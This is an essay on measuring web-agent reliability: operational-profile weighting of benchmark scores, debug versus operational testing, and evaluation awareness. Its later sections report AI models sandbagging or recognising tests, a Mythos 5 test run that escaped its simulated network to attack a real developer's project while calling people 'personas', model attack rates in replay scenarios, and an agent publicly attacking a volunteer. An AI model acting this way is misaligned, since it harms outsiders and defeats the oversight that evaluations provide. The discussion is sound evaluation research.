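
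## From test scores to failure rates in use

The test builder chooses how many altered pages of each kind to include, so an agent's score on those pages doesn't predict how often it will fail in use, even if every item is fair and the weaknesses are real.

Suppose we sort everything an agent meets in use into conditions, such as "page at normal size, button named directly". Let w_c be the share of steps that occur under condition c, and s_c the agent's success rate under it. The success rate in use is then:

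R = Σ w_c s_c, where the weights w_c add up to 1

A test average is the same sum, but with weights chosen by the test builder. If a benchmark has 390 items of each kind, every kind gets the same weight, even if users meet one kind every hour and another never. An artificial test can measure the success rates, but the weights have to come from observing real use.

### One model, three sets of weights

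In GUI-Perturbed, UI-TARS-1.5 hit 91.0% of targets with direct instructions on normal pages and 84.9% on zoomed ones. With relational instructions, it hit 35.0% and 29.6%. The table combines these four rates with different weights. The first row uses the test's equal weights, and the other two use weights for invented users.

| Pages at 70% zoom | Relational instructions | Success per click | Ten successful clicks in a row |
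|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60.1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 5% | 87.6% | 26.6% |
| 10% | 40% | 68.0% | 2.1% |

The full sum for the second row is 0.855 × 91.0 + 0.095 × 84.9 + 0.045 × 35.0 + 0.005 × 29.6 = 87.6. It assumes that people who zoom out give relational instructions as often as everyone else. This turns out to matter very little, as we can see by rearranging the formula:

R = 91.0 − 6.1z − 56.0r + 0.7b

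Here z is the share of clicks on zoomed pages, r is the share with relational instructions, and b is the share with both. Even a large error in b would change R by less than one point. If relational instructions become ten percentage points more common, the success rate falls by 5.6 points, while the same increase in clicks on zoomed pages lowers it by only 0.6 points. A tester with time to measure only one frequency should therefore measure r.

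Wang and colleagues say that scores on standard benchmarks don't reflect reliability in deployment. UI-TARS-1.5 scores 89.7% on one such benchmark, ScreenSpot-v2, and averages 63.0% on the original pages of GUI-Perturbed, where half the instructions are relational. Neither score is a good forecast for every user. The ScreenSpot-v2 score is about 2 points too high for the user in the second row and 22 points too high for the user in the third. The GUI-Perturbed average is about 25 points too low for the user in the second row and 5 points too low for the user in the third.

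The choice of weights can also change which model scores higher. With equal weights, Qwen2.5-VL beats UI-TARS-1.5 by 63.9% to 60.1%. For the user who gives few relational instructions, UI-TARS-1.5 wins by 87.6% to 84.5%, and for the other user, Qwen2.5-VL wins by 69.7% to 68.0%. If 10% of pages are zoomed, Qwen2.5-VL takes the lead when about 28% of instructions are relational. That figure is rough because the two models' margins of error overlap on direct instructions.

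### Ten clicks in a row

The table's last column is the success rate per click raised to the tenth power. This calculation assumes that one miss ruins the task, that each click's conditions are independent of the previous click's, and that nothing else makes successes or failures cluster. GUI-Perturbed can't test any of these assumptions because its items are single clicks.

The first assumption makes the completion rate too low for an agent that checks its work. If the agent notices half its misses, the misses do no damage, and a single retry works as often as a first attempt, its success rate per click rises from 87.6% to 93.0%. Its chance of completing ten clicks rises from 26.6% to about 49%. The true benefit is probably smaller, since whatever caused the first miss is still on the page when the agent retries.

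The second assumption is clearly wrong for zoom. Someone who keeps the browser at 70% keeps it there for all ten clicks, and people may also word their instructions in consistent ways. If the zoom level and the type of instruction stay the same throughout each task, and 40% of instructions are relational, the agent completes 22.2% of ten-click tasks instead of 2.1%, although its success rate per click is still 68.0%. Nearly every task with relational instructions fails, but the other tasks no longer contain any. With 5% relational instructions, the completion rate rises from 26.6% to 35.1%.

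For long tasks, a forecaster needs to know how common each condition is and which conditions tend to follow it. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes a suitable tool called a usage model, which lists the states a system can be in and the probability of moving from each state to the next.

Repeated clicks also magnify uncertainty in the measured rates. Wang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 88.1% to 93.8% for direct instructions on normal pages, and wider intervals for the other three conditions. The 26.6% in the table would be 18.7% if all four true rates were at the bottom of their intervals, and 37.0% if all were at the top.

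### What we can say without the frequencies

A weighted average lies between its lowest and highest components. So if the four conditions cover everything the agent meets, its success rate per click is between 29.6% and 91.0%, whatever the weights. Even at the top of this wide range, the agent completes ten clicks without a miss only 38.9% of the time (0.91^10). A company that needs a 90% success rate on ten-click tasks can therefore reject the agent without studying its users, unless the agent is very good at recovering from misses.

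Knowing just one of the frequencies can narrow the range a lot:

| What the tester knows | Possible success per click |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.6% to 91.0% |
| 10% of pages are zoomed | 34.5% to 90.4% |
| 5% of instructions are relational | 82.1% to 88.2% |

Some comparisons don't depend on the frequencies. GTA1 scored higher than UI-TARS-1.5 in all four conditions, so its average is higher for any mix of those conditions.

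These bounds don't account for conditions that the test left out. If a tenth of real pages have a pop-up over the target and the agent always clicks the pop-up, its success rate could fall below 29.6%. Broad diagnostic coverage therefore helps with forecasting too, because forecasters can weight a condition only after measuring the agent's success rate under it.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers worked on this problem decades before web agents existed. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories developed the operational profile, the list of conditions and their frequencies that supplies the weights in the formula. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) also recommends using the profile to divide development work among a program's functions. In slides for a course on the method, Musa (1999) gives part of a profile for a telephone system. Answered voice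 calls with no pager have a probability of 0.18, unanswered ones 0.17, and fax calls 0.15. A tester who follows this profile uses 15% of the tests for fax calls.

According to *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996), operational profiles were originally meant to make tests as realistic as possible, so that reliability figures would reflect that realism. This kind of realism is representativeness rather than photorealism. A fax call in the test doesn't have to look real, but it has to occur as often as it does in the field.

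*Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability* (Juhlin, 1992) split the profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile, because customers varied too much for a single list to be manageable. The same split suits web agents. Zoom level, screen size and colour theme belong to the configuration, which rarely changes, while the type of task and the wording of instructions belong to usage.

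*Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose measured reliability in beta testing differed from what its developers expected. The developers attributed the difference to an incorrect operational profile and changed their system tests.

A rough profile for an agent need not take much data. If a developer samples 1,000 instructions at random from real use and 5% are relational, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. An error that size shifts the estimated success rate for UI-TARS-1.5 by less than one point. The harder problem is that profiles differ between groups, such as office workers and shoppers, and may change over time. People may reword their instructions once they learn which wordings work, so even a well-measured profile from last year could be out of date.

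### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Testers who collect strange pages are usually trying to find weaknesses, so criticising them for ignoring frequencies may seem unfair. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares testing that looks for failures, which it calls debug testing, with operational testing, which draws inputs from the operational profile and finds whatever failures they cause. It compares the two by how reliable a program is after programmers have fixed everything the tests exposed.

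In their model, each weakness has a failure rate q, the chance that it causes a failure in a single use, and a detection rate d, the chance that a single test exposes it. After T tests, the expected failure rate in use is:

E(Θ) = Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T

Each weakness contributes its failure rate in use, q, multiplied by the chance that every test missed it. In operational testing, the chance that a single test detects the weakness, d, equals q because the tests are a sample of ordinary use. Debug testers hope to make d much larger than q.

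The trouble comes when they succeed with the wrong weaknesses. Suppose an agent has one common weakness that spoils 2% of its steps, and ten rare ones that each spoil 0.01%. Strange test pages expose each rare weakness 5% of the time, but the common one only 0.1% of the time. The formula gives these results:

| | Average number of weaknesses found | Failure rate in use after repairs |
|---|---|---|
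| Before testing | | 2.10% |
| 100 strange pages | 10.0 | 1.81% |
| 100 samples of ordinary use | 1.0 | 0.36% |

The strange pages reveal ten times as many weaknesses but barely improve the agent. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", in which debugging seems to go well but does almost no good. The number of weaknesses found is therefore a poor measure of how much a test set has helped.

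Debug testing can also leave a program with a lower failure rate than operational testing does. In one numerical example from Frankl and colleagues, a program has one weakness with a failure rate of 0.1% and 19 with rates of 0.01%, and the debug tests are good at exposing the largest. After 400 tests, the program's failure rate is 0.226% with debug testing and 0.250% with operational testing. After 10,000 tests, operational testing does better, at 0.07% compared with 0.19%, because the debug tests hardly ever expose the small weaknesses. Frankl and colleagues admit that they had to choose the numbers carefully and that the early advantage is slight.

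For a single rare weakness, debug testing is better if d times the number of debug tests the budget allows is greater than q times the number of operational tests the same budget allows. A program can alter thousands of saved pages, whereas recording and checking real sessions takes people's time. Artificial pages can therefore be the better choice even when each one is less likely than a real session to expose the weakness.

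Deliberately difficult pages are also the only practical option for testing a very reliable agent. If an agent fails once in 10,000 clicks, a sample of 1,000 ordinary clicks contains no failure about 90% of the time. Difficult pages might expose the weakness, but they can't show that the agent has reached its reliability target. Only operational testing can show that, and it would require too many tests to be feasible for extremely low failure rates.

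In the model, programmers completely repair every weakness they find and introduce no new ones. This is optimistic for ordinary software and more so for agents, since trying to repair UI-TARS-1.5 with altered pages didn't help on average. The model's conclusion about priorities still applies, because a developer who can repair only a few weaknesses has even more reason to choose the common ones.

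### Familiar disturbances with unknown frequencies

Using only disturbances that people really encounter may not be enough to avoid the weighting problem. RealGUINoise, the September 2026 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is a good test of this. The team tested agents with 42 kinds of everyday interference, which they call noise, including cookie banners, autoplaying videos, tiny text and incoming phone calls. The benchmark has 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, and most of the web tasks run on saved copies of well-known sites, such as Google, Amazon and the BBC.

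The relative drops across its seven agents, which range from 13.8% to 78.6%, depend heavily on the starting scores. Self-Operating Computer fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. Both lost 13 to 14 percentage points, but the relative drop was 16.6% for Self-Operating Computer and 42.9% for WebVoyager. AppAgent, a phone agent, had the largest relative drop, going from 14 of 35 tasks completed to 3.

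Wu and colleagues present the interference as plausible, describing it as drawn from patterns commonly seen on real devices, but their account of how they chose and built it includes no measurement of how often each kind occurs. The proportions of tasks don't follow real use either. The BBC's site has 11.0% of the web tasks and Google's search engine has 7.6%, and each of the five phone apps has exactly a fifth of the phone tasks.

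Without these frequencies, an agent's owner could get almost any estimate of the failure rate by choosing the mix of noise, because the kinds of noise differ so much in their effects. Timing problems reduced task completion by 35.3%, misleading content by 26.7%, controls that behave unexpectedly by 23.1%, and changes in appearance by 16.0%. Among individual kinds, a greyscale blur had almost no effect, while an incoming call reduced completion by 100%.

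The overall score also depends on the share of tasks that have any interference. Self-Operating Computer scores 84.2% overall if one task in ten is noisy and 74.2% if eight in ten are. The published noisy score applies to a user who has interference on every task.

The test ends each run after ten steps, which also affects its scores. In a pilot study, people completed the sampled tasks within that limit, but an agent that makes a detour can run out of steps while recovering. In one shopping example, a deceptive banner sent an agent to the wrong page, and the agent got back to its search but reached the limit before it could finish. The limit also allows some agents more actions than others, because a step is one cycle of the agent's program, and some programs perform several actions per cycle.

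The second rule, a form of pass@k, gives an agent credit for a task if any of three attempts succeeds. Self-Operating Computer's 85.6% on clean pages could correspond to a single-attempt rate as low as about 48%, if every task were equally hard for it. The equivalent figure on noisy pages would be 34%, making the relative drop 28% rather than 16.6%, so scoring the best of three attempts can hide some of the harm from noise. If the agent always gets the same result on a given task, the published figures also hold for single attempts.

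Errors in judging also make it harder to read these scores as failure rates. GPT-5.5 judged whether each run had succeeded, and its verdicts matched people's in 94% of cases. That is accurate enough to detect drops of 14 points, but not to distinguish an agent that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 3%.

### When a hard test makes models look worse than they are

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) discusses what can happen once results from difficult tests enter the literature. Underclaiming is his term for writing that implies the best current systems are less capable than they are. One of his main examples is a test by Jia and Liang (2017), who used a simple program to add distracting text to items from SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model answers questions about a passage. The added text fooled many leading models but not people.

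| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | Altered, harder version | Altered, easier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The scores, out of 100, measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. Within two years, newer models had roughly halved the errors on the altered questions. Yet Bowman found influential later papers that cited the 2017 result as evidence about current systems. One, Linzen (2020), used it to support the statement that current deep learning systems behave unpredictably on unfamiliar kinds of examples.

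In this case, Bowman objects to using results from old models to judge new ones. He also looked at ten papers on pretrained language models from a 2021 conference, and none analysed a model released after summer 2019. The weighting formula shows a second problem with ReasoNet's score of 39. The score was measured on passages that had been tampered with, so even in 2017 it was not an estimate of how often the model failed on ordinary passages.

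Readers could easily misreport GUI-Perturbed's results in two ways. The 65% miss rate for targets described by position comes from one model with seven billion parameters, so it would be wrong to say that agents in general miss 65% of such targets. Saying that agents miss 40% of targets would be worse, because it would also assume that the test's equal weights match real use. Wang and colleagues encourage the first mistake by claiming in a section heading that GUI models in general lack spatial understanding.

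Bowman makes a separate, stronger objection to adversarially collected tests, whose writers keep only examples that a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero by design if it makes any errors, and similar models also do badly whatever their ability. He points out that one could build such a test against a careful person too, because people sometimes disagree with the majority on questions of judgement. He concludes that absolute scores on these tests are meaningless as measures of capability.

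No set of weights can correct such a score, because the formula requires each condition's success rate on a fair sample of that condition, and here the writers removed the items that a model had answered correctly. GUI-Perturbed doesn't have this flaw. Its reviewers rejected items for being faulty or extremely unrealistic, not because a model had answered them correctly. Its four rates can therefore be used in the formula, but only for the simple pages that passed review.

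Bowman argues that underclaiming is risky because a company that sees a system working well will stop trusting researchers who say it doesn't work, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about harm. He adds that exaggerated claims of success remain a serious problem, and he doesn't want researchers to replace one error with the other.

### Clean sites and costly mistakes

A clean synthetic site also has a weighting problem, because it gives every disturbance a weight of zero. Testing the seven agents only on RealGUINoise's undisturbed pages would have overestimated how well all of them perform for any user who meets interference. It would also have missed differences between the agents. The two phone agents, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, each completed 40.0% of the clean tasks, but on the noisy tasks Mobile-Agent-E completed 25.7% and AppAgent 8.6%. The gap on noisy tasks is only six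 tasks, so part of it could be luck.

Clean pages also made the agents look safer. Wu and colleagues counted a run as safe if the agent took no action they had marked as dangerous. Claude's computer-use agent was safe in 98.6% of clean runs and 78.6% of noisy ones. For AppAgent, the figures were 100% and 54.3%.

A success rate counts all failures equally, so it can obscure a serious risk even when the operational profile is perfect. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of ordinary steps, at a cost of $1 per failure. One step in a thousand is a payment confirmation, where the agent fails 20% of the time at a cost of $5,000 per failure. Its overall success rate is 98.0%. Payment errors make up about 1% of its failures but 98% of its expected losses, and eliminating them would raise the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

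The remedy is to include the cost of a failure, k_c, in the sum:

expected loss per step = Σ w_c(1 − s_c)k_c

Frankl and colleagues deliberately left the consequences of failure out of their model, but suggest applying it separately to failures of different severity. Musa's method also takes severity into account. A table credited to him in lecture slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology sets a target of one failure per 10 hours for failures that cost $10, and one per million hours for failures that kill one or two people. Across the table, the target rate times the financial cost is roughly one dollar per hour.

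Synthetic pages have a clear advantage over a sample of ordinary use for testing rare steps. To be 95% confident that an agent fails on fewer than 1% of payment confirmations, a tester needs about 300 in a row without an error. In ordinary use, collecting 300 confirmations would take 300,000 steps, and any errors would cost real money. A synthetic site can produce them directly, with different amounts, recipients and layouts. The result will apply to real payments only if the synthetic pages cause the same mistakes as real ones, which the tester still has to check on a smaller number of real confirmations.

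## When the model recognises an artificial test

A synthetic payment page may also mislead the tester because the model recognises it as a test. If the account holder is named Test User and every balance is a round number, the model can easily infer that no money will move. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and how much it matters depends on what the test measures.

A test of skill measures whether a model can do something, such as find the Submit button. Recognising the test helps little, because the model still has to find the button. However, a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or recognise a published benchmark and look up the answers. Neither seems a plausible explanation for the missed clicks in GUI-Perturbed, since the models had nothing to look up and no obvious reason to miss.

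A tester who knows only that a model recognised a test of its conduct can't tell whether the score is too good or too bad. Suppose a user asks an agent to prepare a payment and wait for approval, and the approval never comes. One model may wait only because it expects someone to check, when it would have sent a real payment. Another that would have waited with real money may send the payment because the money looks fake.

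Lack of skill can also pass for good conduct. An agent that can't find the Pay button never sends an unauthorised payment.

### Asking, reading and probing

The simplest way to measure recognition is to show a model the record of a conversation or task and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, with 1,000 records from 61 sources and nine leading models. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, updated the method with 746 newer records and 12 models. They ask up to five questions about each record, chosen to suit the model, and calculate a score:

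P(eval) = (1/K) Σ v_k

Here K is the number of questions, and v_k is 1 if the model answers "test" to question k and 0 if it answers "real use". A record that gets four "test" answers out of five scores 0.8.

Both teams report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best model in the 2025 study scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work. In *EvalDetectBench*, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

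These scores show that models rank tests above real use, but not that they recognise real use. When six models judged real coding sessions in another part of the study, about half of their answers were "test". The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. On the same two sets of test records, GPT-5.4 answered "test" at most 5% of the time when asked about the user's motivation, but more than 89% of the time when asked where the record came from.

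Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat the result of asking a model whether it is being tested as an upper limit on how often it notices unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

Researchers can look for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning. This gives a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, since it may do so without mentioning it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of the runs in one set of tests for scheming, while models that don't write out their reasoning made them in fewer than 1%.

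Someone with access to a model's internals can also look for activity associated with recognising a test. Anthropic's researchers used this method on Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of the records from its main behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results). In several other models, researchers have strengthened or suppressed this kind of activity and seen safety-related behaviour change, which is good evidence that recognising a test can affect how a model behaves.

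Making a test look more realistic may not stop a model from recognising it. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) separates a test's formatting, such as multiple-choice options, from an artificial-sounding situation, and finds that larger models depend more on the situation. If this also holds for websites, a perfect copy of a bank's page will do little to hide a test in which the customer's request makes no sense.

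To make a test realistic, OpenAI's researchers take a real conversation, delete the model's last reply and have the model under test write a new one. Nearly all of the material is genuine, but the earlier replies may come from another model with a different style. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the identity of the original model accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in P(eval), and that replacing up to nine messages didn't remove the effect. This shows that style can distort measurements of whether models recognise the test, not that they do.

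### An attack on a real developer

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and treated a real person as part of a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the model's hacking skills on a simulated network, with internet access on and some safety filters off. The model went outside the network and tried to attack the software project of a developer who had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, it called the people involved "personas". AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

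This was not the only such run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The test was meant to measure the model's skill, but it accidentally tested its conduct as well.

In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI's researchers as unsure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tried to find out by replaying the incident without internet access, as described in AISI's full technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added between 0 and 16 clarifications that stated or suggested the developer was a real person outside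 the test. They then let the model continue, 25 times for each number of clarifications.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers stopped and asked it directly, though, about four clarifications were usually enough for it to say that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. An explicit instruction not to attack was much more effective at changing what the model did, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

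If the belief that the developer was simulated had caused the attacks, evidence against it should have reduced them. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was doing something like motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. They list 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real, and every one favoured the answer "simulated". One was that the clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. Another was that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

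Anthropic got a partly different result when it studied a separate incident in which Mythos 5 had also reached the real internet by mistake. As before, making it clearer that the environment was real had little effect on the model's actions, but unambiguous evidence did stop it. The model's belief about whether the environment was real may therefore have mattered somewhat in that case, though it should have stopped on far weaker evidence.

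### Why newer models attacked less

To see how common this behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a hacking exercise, a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver an attack on an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted an attack | Main stated reason for not attacking | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
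|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not permitted | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not permitted | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not permitted | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not permitted | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not permitted | Under 10% |
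| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but the result is less reassuring for GPT-5.5, which mostly gave up because it found no workable route. A more skilled model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because it ran out of room for text before the end of 153 of its 200 runs.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked. This may be because their training had improved or because they recognised a test of conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. The newer Claude models raised the possibility much more often, so AISI can't say how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic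 puts more weight on training.

Anthropic has some evidence for this. In its study of the earlier incidents, adding more safety-related exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training hadn't included. But in Anthropic's simulated version of the other Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. AISI's figures for the two newer models are 1% and 0.3%. The two teams used different scenarios and counted different actions, so neither set of figures is wrong, but neither shows how often these models misbehave in use.

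The usual pre-release checks missed the problem. In June 2026, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, although Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often in AISI's scenarios. Anthropic later explained that it had never tried a scenario that mixed signs of simulation and reality and offered no permitted solution. This was a failure of diagnostic coverage, and a strange scenario like this would have been worth including even if few users would ever encounter one.

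### Role-play or conduct under pressure

Critics of contrived scenarios say that they elicit role-play. If a test gives an agent a motive, an opportunity and no acceptable way to finish, the model may just be continuing the story. On this view, its misconduct is not evidence of how it would behave in ordinary work.

Defenders answer that such scenarios show what a model can do under pressure, which is also how Mook defended artificial experiments. In a July 2026 post on simulations designed to bring out misconduct, Anthropic cites a real case as a warning sign. A volunteer rejected a software agent's contribution to a programming project, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The case shows that such conduct can occur outside a test, but not that any particular simulation predicts it.

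The role-play explanation can be tested, because it implies that a model would stop once it had good evidence that the situation was real. Mythos 5 didn't stop in AISI's replays, which counts against role-play as the whole explanation for that model. The replays were simulations too, so the model could have noticed this and disregarded the clarifications, but its answers to direct questions make this less likely. The role-play explanation is still open for GPT-6 Astra, which recognised the simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replay results.

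Researchers could also test this question by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognition. If Opus 5.5 still never attacked, better training would be the more likely reason for its good score. If it began attacking as often as Mythos 5, recognising the test had probably kept it from attacking before. As with any edit to a model's internals, the result could be an artefact of an unnatural state, so records of what agents do in real work, most of which developers hold, would be a valuable check.

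The two sides also disagree about how to treat a model's statement that its surroundings are fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model makes this statement, partly because models also make it outside tests. OpenAI found reasoning of this kind in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Anthropic is more cautious about such evidence from its newer models, which took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

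I think AISI's recommendation is right for deciding whether a danger exists. A model that attacks a real developer's project does the same harm even if it has described him as a character. But a model that attacks only when it has good reason to think its target is fake is much less dangerous than one that ignores evidence that its target is real, and a single misconduct score doesn't distinguish them. How often either would cause harm depends on how often such situations arise in use.

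### Recognition on altered web pages

No published study appears to have measured whether models recognise visually altered web pages as tests. *EvalDetectBench* uses text records, and the work on formatting and context uses text prompts, so neither shows how a model interprets clashing colours or shuffled buttons.

The gap matters little for GUI-Perturbed, which measures skill one click at a time. It matters more for tests like RealGUINoise, where Claude's computer-use agent acted less safely on pages with interference. The interference probably confused or deceived the agent, but it may also have made the pages look fake and the dangers look unreal. A paired test alone can't separate these effects, because one change can alter both what the agent sees and whether it treats the consequences as real.

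A researcher could begin to separate the two effects by restyling a payment page in steps, from normal to bizarre, and running the task in which approval never comes at each step. The researcher would ask a second copy of the model whether the same pages came from a test, so that the question couldn't affect how the first copy behaved. If unauthorised payments rose only where the second copy began to answer "test", recognition would be a plausible cause. The researcher could then keep the bizarre page but add a believable transaction history and a sensible request, and see whether the payments stopped.
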